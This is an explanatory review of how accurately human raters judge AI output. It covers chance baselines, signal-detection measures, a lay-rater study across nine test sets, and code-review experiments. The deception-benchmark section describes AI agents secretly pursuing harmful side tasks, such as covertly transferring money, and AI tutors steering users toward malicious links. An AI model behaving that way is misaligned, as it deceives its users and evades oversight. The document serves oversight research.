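# Where human raters of AI work are near chance accuracy, and which aids raise it

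## What it means for a rater to be at chance

AI developers rely on human raters to judge what their systems produce. A rater reads an answer, a document, a program or a conversation and gives a verdict on it. Specialist raters are those with training in the subject, and the rest are lay raters. Researchers have measured how often raters' verdicts are right in four kinds of task (code review, long documents, scientific claims and subtle deception), and some of the scores are close to what guessing would give.

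An experimenter scores a rater by comparing each verdict with a gold label, the verdict the experimenter treats as true. Chance accuracy is the share of verdicts that random guessing would get right on average, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 25% with four. The same people with the same knowledge can score above or below chance depending on the task and the measure the experimenter reports.

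### Why people rate AI output

One reason is training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method of that name into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The usual formula linking choices to scores, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, is

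P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The effect of rater error follows directly. If raters choose at random between a right answer and a wrong one, the probability is 0.5, the best-fitting difference in score is zero, and the comparison teaches the reward model nothing. If they prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, the fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the next step trains the language model towards it.

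Human preferences are now only one part of this training. Lambert also describes a newer method that rewards a model for its results in domains where answers can be verified. Raters therefore matter most where answers can't be verified, which is also where it is hardest to find out whether the raters are right.

Developers also use ratings to test models, for example by comparing how often two models break a rule. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show how an imperfect judge, human or AI, affects that comparison. If the judge flags a share H of the outputs that break the rule and a share F of those that do not, a true difference of Δx between the models' rates of rule-breaking appears as (H − F)·Δx. With H = 0.5 and F = 0.1, a gap of ten percentage points appears as four, and when H equals F, no gap appears at all.

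In the AI-assisted social science that *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes, a principal investigator approves or stops each study. In the experiment, approving output with at least one critical defect counted as a failure, and stopping a flawed study counted as a success. That scoring suits a system meant to keep bad claims out of print. But an investigator who stopped every study would have a perfect record, so the count means little without the number of sound studies stopped.

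### Four different jobs

"Evaluating AI output" can mean answering a question oneself, judging whether a given answer is right, finding the error in an answer, or choosing the better of two outputs. Papers often mix these tasks, but a score on one cannot substitute for a score on another.

The score a person can get without knowing anything is different for answering questions and for judging answers. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) uses the example of a multiple-choice exam with K options. A student who guesses is right 1/K of the time, but someone predicting whether that guess is right can say "wrong" every time and score 1 − 1/K. With four options, the student scores 25% and the predictor scores 75%, though neither knows anything. A score of 70% at judging guessed answers can therefore be worse, relative to these baselines, than a score of 30% at answering.

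Finding an error is a further step beyond judging that an answer contains one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on the separate tasks of answering, judging whether an answer contains a flaw, writing a critique that names the flaw, and judging whether a critique is valid. They expected judging a critique to be easier than writing one, since confirming a reported bug takes less work than finding one. As models grew, their critique-writing showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to judge whether an answer was flawed. Some of the models could apparently tell that an answer was flawed without being able to say how. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a related result, in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong even when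 they could write a correct one from scratch. Both findings concern models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for people, but they show that it is possible to do one of these tasks well and another badly.

Chance accuracy is easiest to define when a rater chooses the better of two outputs. It is 50%, provided the better output appears first as often as second. But this choice only ranks the outputs, so a rater can correctly pick the better of two wrong answers without learning that both are wrong.

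### The measures

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for studying people who watch for faint signals. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to human oversight of AI, with errors as the signal. A *hit* is then an incorrect output that the rater rejects, and a *miss* is one that the rater approves. A *false alarm* is a correct output that the rater rejects, and the fourth outcome is a correct output that the rater approves.

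| Measure | Formula | Value for a coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct approvals) / all outputs | 50% |
| Hit rate, H | hits / incorrect outputs | 50% |
| Wrong approval rate | misses / incorrect outputs = 1 − H | 50% |
| False alarm rate, F | false alarms / correct outputs | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | (H + 1 − F) / 2 | 50% |
| Sensitivity index, d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 0 |
| Criterion, c | −½ [z(H) + z(F)] | 0 |

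The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The index d′ measures how well a rater separates incorrect from correct outputs. The criterion c measures how much evidence the rater wants before rejecting an output, so a rater with a lower c rejects outputs more readily.

Papers define "positive" differently, which often causes confusion. The "false positive rate" is the wrong approval rate in papers that count approval as positive, and the false alarm rate in papers that count flagging as positive. The definition of a hit also varies. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, and a hit was a "yes" when the theme was there. The experiment shows why d′ and c should be kept separate. Recommendations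 from an AI with 70% accuracy did not significantly change overall accuracy or d′, but they lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, meaning that people said "yes" on less evidence. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their c was no different.

### A worked example

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers, 90 of which are correct. One approves all 100. The other catches half of the errors (5 hits) and wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct answers (9 false alarms).

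| Rater | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wrong approval rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90% | 50% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Catches half the errors | 86% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first rater has the higher accuracy despite catching no wrong answers. Compared with approving everything, each hit adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one, so the second rater ends up with four fewer correct verdicts. With these hit and false alarm rates, careful reading raises accuracy only when more than one answer in six is wrong. In a set with 50 wrong answers, the second rater would score 70% and the first 50%. Balanced accuracy is 70% for the second rater and 50% for the first in both sets.

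Collot and colleagues report a real case of this. On 1,000 outputs with a violation rate of 8.3%, one AI judge caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of acceptable outputs, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). They argue for balanced accuracy when comparing models, because both kinds of mistake distort the comparison. Someone accepting work for use may have good reason to weigh a missed violation more heavily than a false alarm, or the reverse, and then neither measure is enough to determine which judge is better.

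d′ is undefined in the table because z(0) is minus infinity. Replacing both zero rates with 0.01 gives a d′ of 0, the correct value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-linear correction, which in its usual form adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms and 1 to the number of outputs of each kind. With 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones, that would give the rater who approves everything a d′ of about 0.85. Corrected values from small and lopsided sets may therefore be misleading.

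### Detection rates have no fixed chance level

Many experiments plant errors in a text or program and report the detection rate, the share of known errors that raters find. The rate expected from guessing depends on how often the rater rejects outputs. A rater who rejects 30% of outputs at random will reject, on average, 30% of the faulty ones, and a rater who rejects everything will reject them all. When the rater has to point to the error, that rate also depends on the number of possible locations. A rater who marks one line at random has a 5% chance of finding a single faulty line in a 20-line program and a 0.1% chance in a 1,000-line one.

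A detection rate should therefore be reported with a false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues tested AI overseers, not people, on restaurant recommendations with planted errors. The hit rate never fell below 99% for any of the five overseers, but one overseer's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendation came with a longer account of how the AI had checked its work. Even with a hit rate of 100%, a false alarm rate of 96% gives a balanced accuracy of 52%. The experimenters also recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation violated, and 98% of the hits did. The same check on human raters distinguishes cases where they found the error from cases where they rejected the work by luck.

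### Agreement is not accuracy

When there is no gold label, researchers often report how much raters agree. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label 200 claims as factual or not. The students agreed on 73% of the claims, and an AI judge agreed with each student slightly more often (76.5% and 77%). The paper takes this as support for using the AI judge.

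With 73% agreement, the students' average accuracy could be anything from 13.5% to 86.5%, because exactly one of them is correct on the 27% of claims where they differ, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. If the two were equally accurate and erred independently, it would be about 84%, but raters with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Raters can also agree often by chance. Two people who each approve 90% of outputs at random agree 82% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), so that 0 means no more agreement than chance. It does not correct for shared mistakes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a κ of 0.80 between its two strongest independent AI judges of deception, and adds that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", since nobody has true labels for those responses.

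Low agreement is more informative, because raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) asked 468 online workers to assess how far AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while an AI judge's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. The paper does not treat the workers' ratings as ground truth.

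Gold labels are also judgements, and they can depend on how the labelling is done. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), agreement (κ) between one AI labeller, GPT-5.4, and the main human annotator was 0.30 with one prompt and 0.79 with another, on the same complete answers. A second human's agreement with the main annotator was 0.83. If a share e of gold labels is wrong, independently of the rater's own mistakes, a rater who is right with probability a on a two-way question will be marked right with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With one label in ten wrong, a rater who is right 70% of the time will score about 66%. Label errors of this kind pull every score towards 50%, so a competent rater can appear to be near chance.

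### Scores below chance

Raters with no information score near 50% on balanced two-way questions. If raters stay at 35% over hundreds of judgements, something about the wrong outputs, such as fluent prose or a persuasive adviser, must be consistently misleading them. Collot and colleagues note that reversing a classifier's verdicts would correct a negative H − F. This is seldom practical with people, because nobody knows beforehand which outputs will mislead them.

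Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each one four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants answered alone, then questioned an AI and could revise their answers. The AI's own answer, collected beforehand, was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. Participants ended up right in 72 of these 192 cases, or 37.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even that figure slightly overstates how well they did against a wrong AI, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI argued for the right option during the conversation, and in 4 the participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Questions that fool an AI may also fool people unaided, so the best comparison is with the same people's answers before they consulted it.

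### How many judgements it takes

Small experiments cannot distinguish a rater who is slightly better than chance from one who is guessing. Someone who judges 50 items with two possible answers each must get 32 right, or 64%, before a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out guessing. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a paper on brain recordings in which the same statistical problem arises, puts the threshold at 56% for 200 items.

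Distinguishing a true accuracy of 55% from 50% takes about 780 independent judgements, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recchia and colleagues had 768 judgements, four from each participant, and found an unaided accuracy of 55% (95% confidence interval 51% to 58%), slightly better than guessing. With 50 judgements, the same 55% would have had an interval from about 41% to 69%, and a paper reporting "no better than chance" would have had very little evidence for that claim.

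Judgements by one person, or about one item, are also not fully independent. If verdicts from the same participant correlate at 0.1, then 768 judgements, four from each participant, carry as much information as about 590 independent ones. Rare errors add to the uncertainty. A rater who catches 5 of 10 errors has a hit rate of 50%, with an interval from 19% to 81%, no matter how many correct answers they also judged.

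### Guessing, the common verdict and deference

A rater's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with what a person could score without judging the work. The lowest baseline is guessing. The next is always giving the more common verdict, which gives 90% accuracy in the worked example. The third is the deference baseline, the accuracy a rater would get by always accepting the AI's answer.

When raters judge an AI's own answers and most of those are right, always giving the more common verdict is as accurate as always deferring to the AI, because both mean approving everything. The two baselines differ when the AI advises on somebody else's work. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are correct and an AI reviewer gives the right verdict on 80 of them. Approving everything is then right 90% of the time, and following the reviewer is right 80% of the time. Experimenters can also set the deference baseline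 themselves. If they make an adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, deferring is right 50% of the time, and raters beat that baseline far more easily than they would with an adviser who is usually right.

Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues scored 55% working alone and 71% after questioning the AI. The second score is well above guessing, but it is below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's answer every time, and the difference is statistically significant. They fell short because they overrode about 103 right answers and only 72 wrong ones. If we treat each override as a rejection, their balanced accuracy was about 60% and their d′ about 0.6. They therefore had some ability to spot the AI's errors, but too little to improve on an AI that was right three times out of four.

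Raters can also beat the deference baseline without checking the model's work well. In an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model without anyone assessing the model's arguments, but its advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions that people can already answer.

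A rater who always defers to the AI also has a wrong approval rate of 100%. Overreliance, or accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, barely lowers overall accuracy when the AI seldom errs. So an experiment on helping raters has to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

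## One pool of lay raters tested on nine kinds of task

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, because the raters, pay and instructions change along with the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave one pool of lay raters questions from nine existing test sets, covering knowledge, factuality, long texts and deception. The researchers wanted to know whether people and an AI together could be right more often than either alone, so they first measured how well people did without help.

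### How the study worked

The study used 1,886 questions and 420 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants had experience evaluating AI models but did not need training in any of the subjects. On average, each person answered 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question, for £15 an hour. They could search the web and use AI tools but were told not to rely on AI alone. At least three people answered each question, and each rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

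The comparison was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered every question 20 times, and its most common answer counted.

In six of the nine sets, raters answered a question themselves and saw no AI answer, so their scores measure how well they answer questions rather than how well they judge AI work. Raters judged an AI's behaviour only in the three deception sets.

The researchers also looked for test sets on which AI substantially outperforms lay people. That choice partly explains the average gap of 19 percentage points between people and GPT-5-mini, so the figure isn't an estimate for tasks in general.

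### Scores against chance

The table gives accuracy on the 60% of questions that the researchers did not use for tuning. "Majority vote" is the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

| Test set | Question format | Questions | Chance | Individual raters | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | Free text | 180 | about 0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
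| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | Free text | 180 | about 0% | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY, hard questions (long texts) | Multiple choice | 180 | | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Four options | 88 | 25% | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | Mixed | 232 | | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Mixed | 88 | | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
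| Hidden Agenda (deception) | Yes or no | 60 | 50% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | Yes or no | 60 | 50% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | Yes or no | 64 | 50% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All except SimpleQA | | 952 | | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The chance column is blank where the paper's appendix doesn't make clear how many options there were. A random guess on a free-text question is almost never right, so the raters' 58.5% on FACTS Search is far above chance, even though it is 28 points below GPT-5-mini's score.

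On GPQA Diamond, individual raters scored about 38%, which was closer to the score expected from guessing than to the AI's score. A person who knew the answers to 18% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same. This part of the study is flawed because the correct answer was always Option 1. Xu and colleagues checked whether raters favoured that position and found that they picked Option 1 on 38.2% of GPQA answers, against 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets. But when Option 1 is always right, the rate of picking it is the same as the accuracy, so the 38.2% can't be used to detect a bias. The 20.9% suggests that raters had no general preference for the first option.

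Raters scored 51.5% on hard QuALITY questions, which is almost certainly well above chance. The check on option positions assumes four options for the multiple-choice sets, which would put chance at 25%. Raters still scored 29 points below GPT-5-mini. Each question comes with a full-length story, and people spent about three minutes on the average question, so some of them may not have read the whole text.

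The two mixed sets are harder to compare with chance. The paper's detailed tables label the BIG-Bench questions "bbeh", the abbreviation for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that random answers score 8.4% on the full set. The study used only some of those questions, so the comparison is rough, but 24.0% is probably better than guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, 9.5% could be near chance or clearly above it, depending on how many questions were multiple choice.

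A majority vote added about ten points of accuracy on FACTS Search and QuALITY but nothing on Web of Lies. If raters who are each right 73.3% of the time made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right about 82% of the time. The vote's accuracy stayed at 73.3%, so raters must have been wrong about the same conversations, and adding more raters of the same kind would not fix that.

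### What the deception sets ask

In all three deception sets, the rater reads a transcript and judges whether the AI assistant's behaviour is suspicious. In SHADE-Arena, the AI carries out office work such as sorting emails or booking travel, and may be secretly pursuing a harmful side task. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be steering a person towards something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, the AI discusses a factual question with someone and may be defending a wrong answer. The researchers removed the AI's secret instructions and written reasoning, which would have made the deception too easy to spot.

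About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive (64% in Hidden Agenda and 67% in the other two sets). Random guessing would therefore score 50%, and labelling every transcript suspicious would score 64% or 67%. Raters clearly beat both baselines only on Hidden Agenda, and their majority vote there was right on one more transcript than GPT-5-mini. On Web of Lies they scored 73.3%, with a rough 95% interval of 67% to 80%. That is better than random guessing but may be no better than labelling every transcript suspicious.

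Raters were at chance only on SHADE-Arena. Their 43.8% accuracy comes from 192 answers, which gives an interval of about 37% to 51% even if we treat the answers as independent. GPT-5-mini's 57.8% on 64 transcripts isn't clearly different from guessing either, and it is lower than the score from labeling every transcript suspicious.

Reluctance to accuse the AI would be enough to produce a score below 50%, and it is a simpler explanation than transcripts misleading people. If 67% of transcripts are deceptive, a rater who can't tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones and answers "suspicious" 32% of the time will score about 44%. The paper doesn't report hit and false alarm rates separately, and the overall score is compatible with a hit rate anywhere from 16% to 65%.

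The gold labels are another source of doubt. The researchers labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive if the AI completed both its official task and the harmful one, and non-deceptive if it completed only the official one. A rater who noticed a failed attempt at harm and called it suspicious would therefore be marked wrong. In Hidden Agenda, accuracy could instead be inflated. The researchers made the harmless transcripts by keeping the first three turns of a real conversation and having GPT-4o-mini write the rest, so raters may have had clues unrelated to deception.

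### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

The researchers tested two aids on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They took the bottom 20% of BIG-Bench and the bottom 10% of every other set except SimpleQA. This gave 191 questions, 122 of them in the test split. GPT-5-mini answered 46 of those 122 correctly (37.7%).

The first kind of help was a pair of suggested answers. GPT-5-mini wrote its two most likely answers to each question and briefly explained them, using web search or code when needed. A new group of 46 raters saw each question with both suggestions, then gave their own answers. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own accuracy. The majority vote's accuracy rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

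| GPT-5-mini's own answer | Unaided raters | Raters shown two answers | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

About two thirds of the extra correct answers came from questions that GPT-5-mini had right. Xu and colleagues conclude that the aid leads to overreliance, and the raters' behavior supports this. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases, against 29% when they rejected the suggestions. (An adopted suggestion could be right because the second one sometimes was.) The aid raised accuracy by 12 points more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 7 points, so it isn't statistically significant. The aid also didn't measurably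 reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong.

The suggestions seemed to help most when they made checking easier. With a suggested answer to a question about a long story, raters knew what to look for in the text, and 10 of the 24 questions on which raters benefited from a correct suggestion came from QuALITY. On 15 questions, however, neither suggestion was right, and the majority answer was wrong with the aid but right without it. Eight of these were from FACTS Search, where raters could have looked up the answer.

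### Splitting a question into subtasks

The second aid had more steps:

1. GPT-5-mini divided the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each subtask and stated its confidence from 0 to 1.
3. The rater saw all the subtasks and the AI's answers. They had to answer those where its confidence was below 0.8 (one in five) and could correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combined the answers into a final one.

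Fifty-nine people used this aid. The table counts the questions that each method got right, using majority votes for the raters.

| Test set | Questions | Unaided | Two answers shown | Subtasks | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
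| Three deception sets | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Subtasks lowered accuracy overall, and the gains on individual sets amount to a few questions each. The improvement on QuALITY is also weak evidence about raters, because GPT-5-mini passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score equals GPT-5-mini's own. FACTS Search provides better evidence for the method. Raters received almost half of its subtasks, typically single facts to look up as part of a longer chain, and the final score was higher than that of either the AI or unaided raters. This result is promising but tentative, because the set had only 20 questions.

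The method got none of the 17 deception questions right, because none of its subtasks was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini split one conversation, in which a tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link, into ten subtasks about gardening. It split another, in which an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, into 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and referred none of them to the rater. Guessing would have done far better on yes-or-no questions, so the combining step must have consistently produced wrong or irrelevant answers.

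GPQA questions failed for a different reason. Most required several pieces of specialist knowledge at once. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask confidently but wrongly, so the rater had nothing left to do.

### Why routing by confidence added so little

Instead of helping raters, one can choose between the human's answer and the AI's for each question. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had found that choosing by the AI's confidence beat both people and AI at fact-checking. Xu and colleagues tried this on all their sets except SimpleQA, which they left out because GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect on it.

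They first adjusted the stated confidence of people and AI to match how often each was right, using the 40% of questions set aside for tuning. The simplest rule used the AI's answer if its confidence was above a threshold and the human majority's answer otherwise. Other rules also used the people's confidence. The best of them raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or four more correct answers out of 952.

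| Who was right | Questions | Share | Mean AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only GPT-5-mini | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the human majority | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

Even perfect routing would raise accuracy only to 77.8%, by adding the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to those questions, because it was least confident where people were wrong too. A threshold low enough to keep the AI's correct answers mostly sends people questions they can't answer, while a higher one starts replacing correct AI answers with wrong human ones. The best rule sent people only 9 of the 85 questions. Even choosing the threshold on the test questions themselves would have added only 0.6 points.

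On the deception sets, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not distinguish its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, since either was about as likely to have the higher confidence. This matters because 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right came from these sets, and the researchers see deception as a promising area for combining people and AI. However, half of those 28 came from SHADE-Arena, where GPT-5-mini was wrong on 27 transcripts and people were right on 14 of them. Flipping a coin would be expected to get 13 or 14 right. People's correct answers on those 14 transcripts may therefore be luck, which no routing rule could exploit.

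Hidden Agenda gives better evidence that people and the AI have different strengths. People detected social manipulation, such as steering someone towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats such as disguised links. But each pattern rests on a handful of transcripts.

### Limits, and a larger study with newer models

The routing test had very low statistical power. The researchers estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if there were no gain. They also note that all the raters were lay people, that GPT-5-mini was the only AI, and that it may have seen some of these public questions in training. Specialists might do much better on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

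In a follow-up that deals with some of these limits, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, with versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini as the AIs. They chose tasks that were hard for AI, so people and AI were closer in accuracy. The majority of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, but routing again failed to take advantage of this. Averaged over 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and type of help, the best routing rule was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the more accurate source.

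The larger study gives less reason to show raters the AI's answers. With up to three suggestions from Sonnet, the accuracy of the raters' majority vote fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% to 61.7%), which hid the loss. A revised form of the subtask method, using Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but also reduced accuracy where the AI was wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of these changes. The earlier study found no such loss, possibly because it tested its aids only where the AI was unsure, and suggestions may do more damage when the AI is confidently wrong.

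Shi and colleagues also put the suggestions in random order and hid the AI's confidence. In the earlier study, raters had seemed to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. But on one set of deceptive and honest AI responses, only 11% of the raters' choices among the suggestions were correct when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right. Because the order was random, it can't explain this low accuracy. Raters may have found the explanation for the wrong answer more convincing, or may have shared the AI's mistake from the start.

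## Code review by experienced developers

In most software teams, a second developer reads each proposed change before it joins the main program, a practice called code review. Unlike the lay raters that Xu and colleagues recruited, these reviewers are specialists, and many of them read other people's code every day. They still miss many known flaws, and how many they miss depends heavily on what the experimenter asks them to look for.

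### Correct, flawed or fit to merge

A reviewer may judge whether a program is correct, whether a change contains a particular flaw, or whether the project should merge the change (add it to the main code). Each of these judgments needs its own measure of accuracy.

An experimenter can check people's judgments of whether a program is correct by running the program on test inputs. One experiment did this with AI-written solutions to programming problems from the APPS test set. These judgments can be scored by accuracy, or by balanced accuracy when most of the programs are correct.

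The natural measure of how well reviewers catch a particular flaw is the detection rate, reported alongside the false alarm rate. Reviewers should have to name the flaw, because they could object to many other things in a 150-line change.

Merge decisions are harder to score because maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project, also consider style, readability and the project's plans. The only available gold label is another maintainer's decision, so experimenters can measure agreement but not accuracy.

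### Known flaws in human-written code

Most of the experiments concern vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 experiment in which 30 paid developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if reviewers differ in how readily they object (the criterion c).

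In the 2021 experiment, 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a Java code change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security beforehand. They gave 80 people a version open to SQL injection, in which the program puts a user's input directly into a database query, letting an attacker rewrite the query. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. The two flaws have the same root cause and similar fixes, but SQL injection is a textbook example of a security flaw.

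Of 80 people, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, and of 66 people, 14 (21%) found the unchecked number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 (52%) noticed. The researchers then told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number, bringing the totals to 81% and 32%. No group looked again without the warning, so some of these people might have succeeded on a second reading anyway.

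When the researchers asked why people had missed the unchecked number, people said in eight answers that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. If the researchers had asked only whether the code was vulnerable, those people would have been counted as correct.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a prompt by comparing separate groups. In the study, 150 people reviewed a 160-line Java change that handled user registration. About 71% had at least three years of professional experience, and 65% reviewed code daily. The change had two vulnerabilities. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

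One group received no special instructions. A second was told to look for security problems and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist of either 22 questions or 7 questions tailored to this change.

| Condition | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
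| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The researchers report that people who received the instruction, with or without a checklist, were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds (found divided by not found). Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% with no instruction to 54% with the instruction alone, a factor of about 4.4. The odds of finding the MD5 flaw rose about sixfold. The odds of finding the logged password rose about 28-fold, but that number depends on the one person who found it without being asked.

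Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction. The tailored one included questions relevant to both flaws, yet 22 of the 41 people who used it missed the logged password. But the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. The estimated odds of finding the MD5 flaw were 1.3 times as high with the tailored checklist, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 4.

The instruction probably works by directing attention. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what they look for in a review. Only 9 mentioned security unprompted, but once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. But an instruction can't supply missing knowledge. Among participants in the 2022 experiment who had the instruction and still missed MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience.

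Every participant reviewed code with both flaws, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the instruction would make people reject a sound change. Real and false reports were linked in the 2013 experiment, so false alarms may well have risen too. But reviewers objecting at random would seldom name the right flaw, so the extra detections must mostly have come from knowledge that reviewers already had and weren't using.

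### Reviews in a working project

Experiments with short, unfamiliar programs leave out much of what reviewers know about their own projects. For *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) collected real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. In 516 of them, reviewers caught a security flaw, and in 374 they approved a change that contributed to one.

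The researchers found the 516 successes by searching review comments for security-related words, and the failures by tracing known vulnerabilities back to the changes that caused them. Because these methods differ and both miss undiscovered flaws, the share of successes (58%) is not a detection rate.

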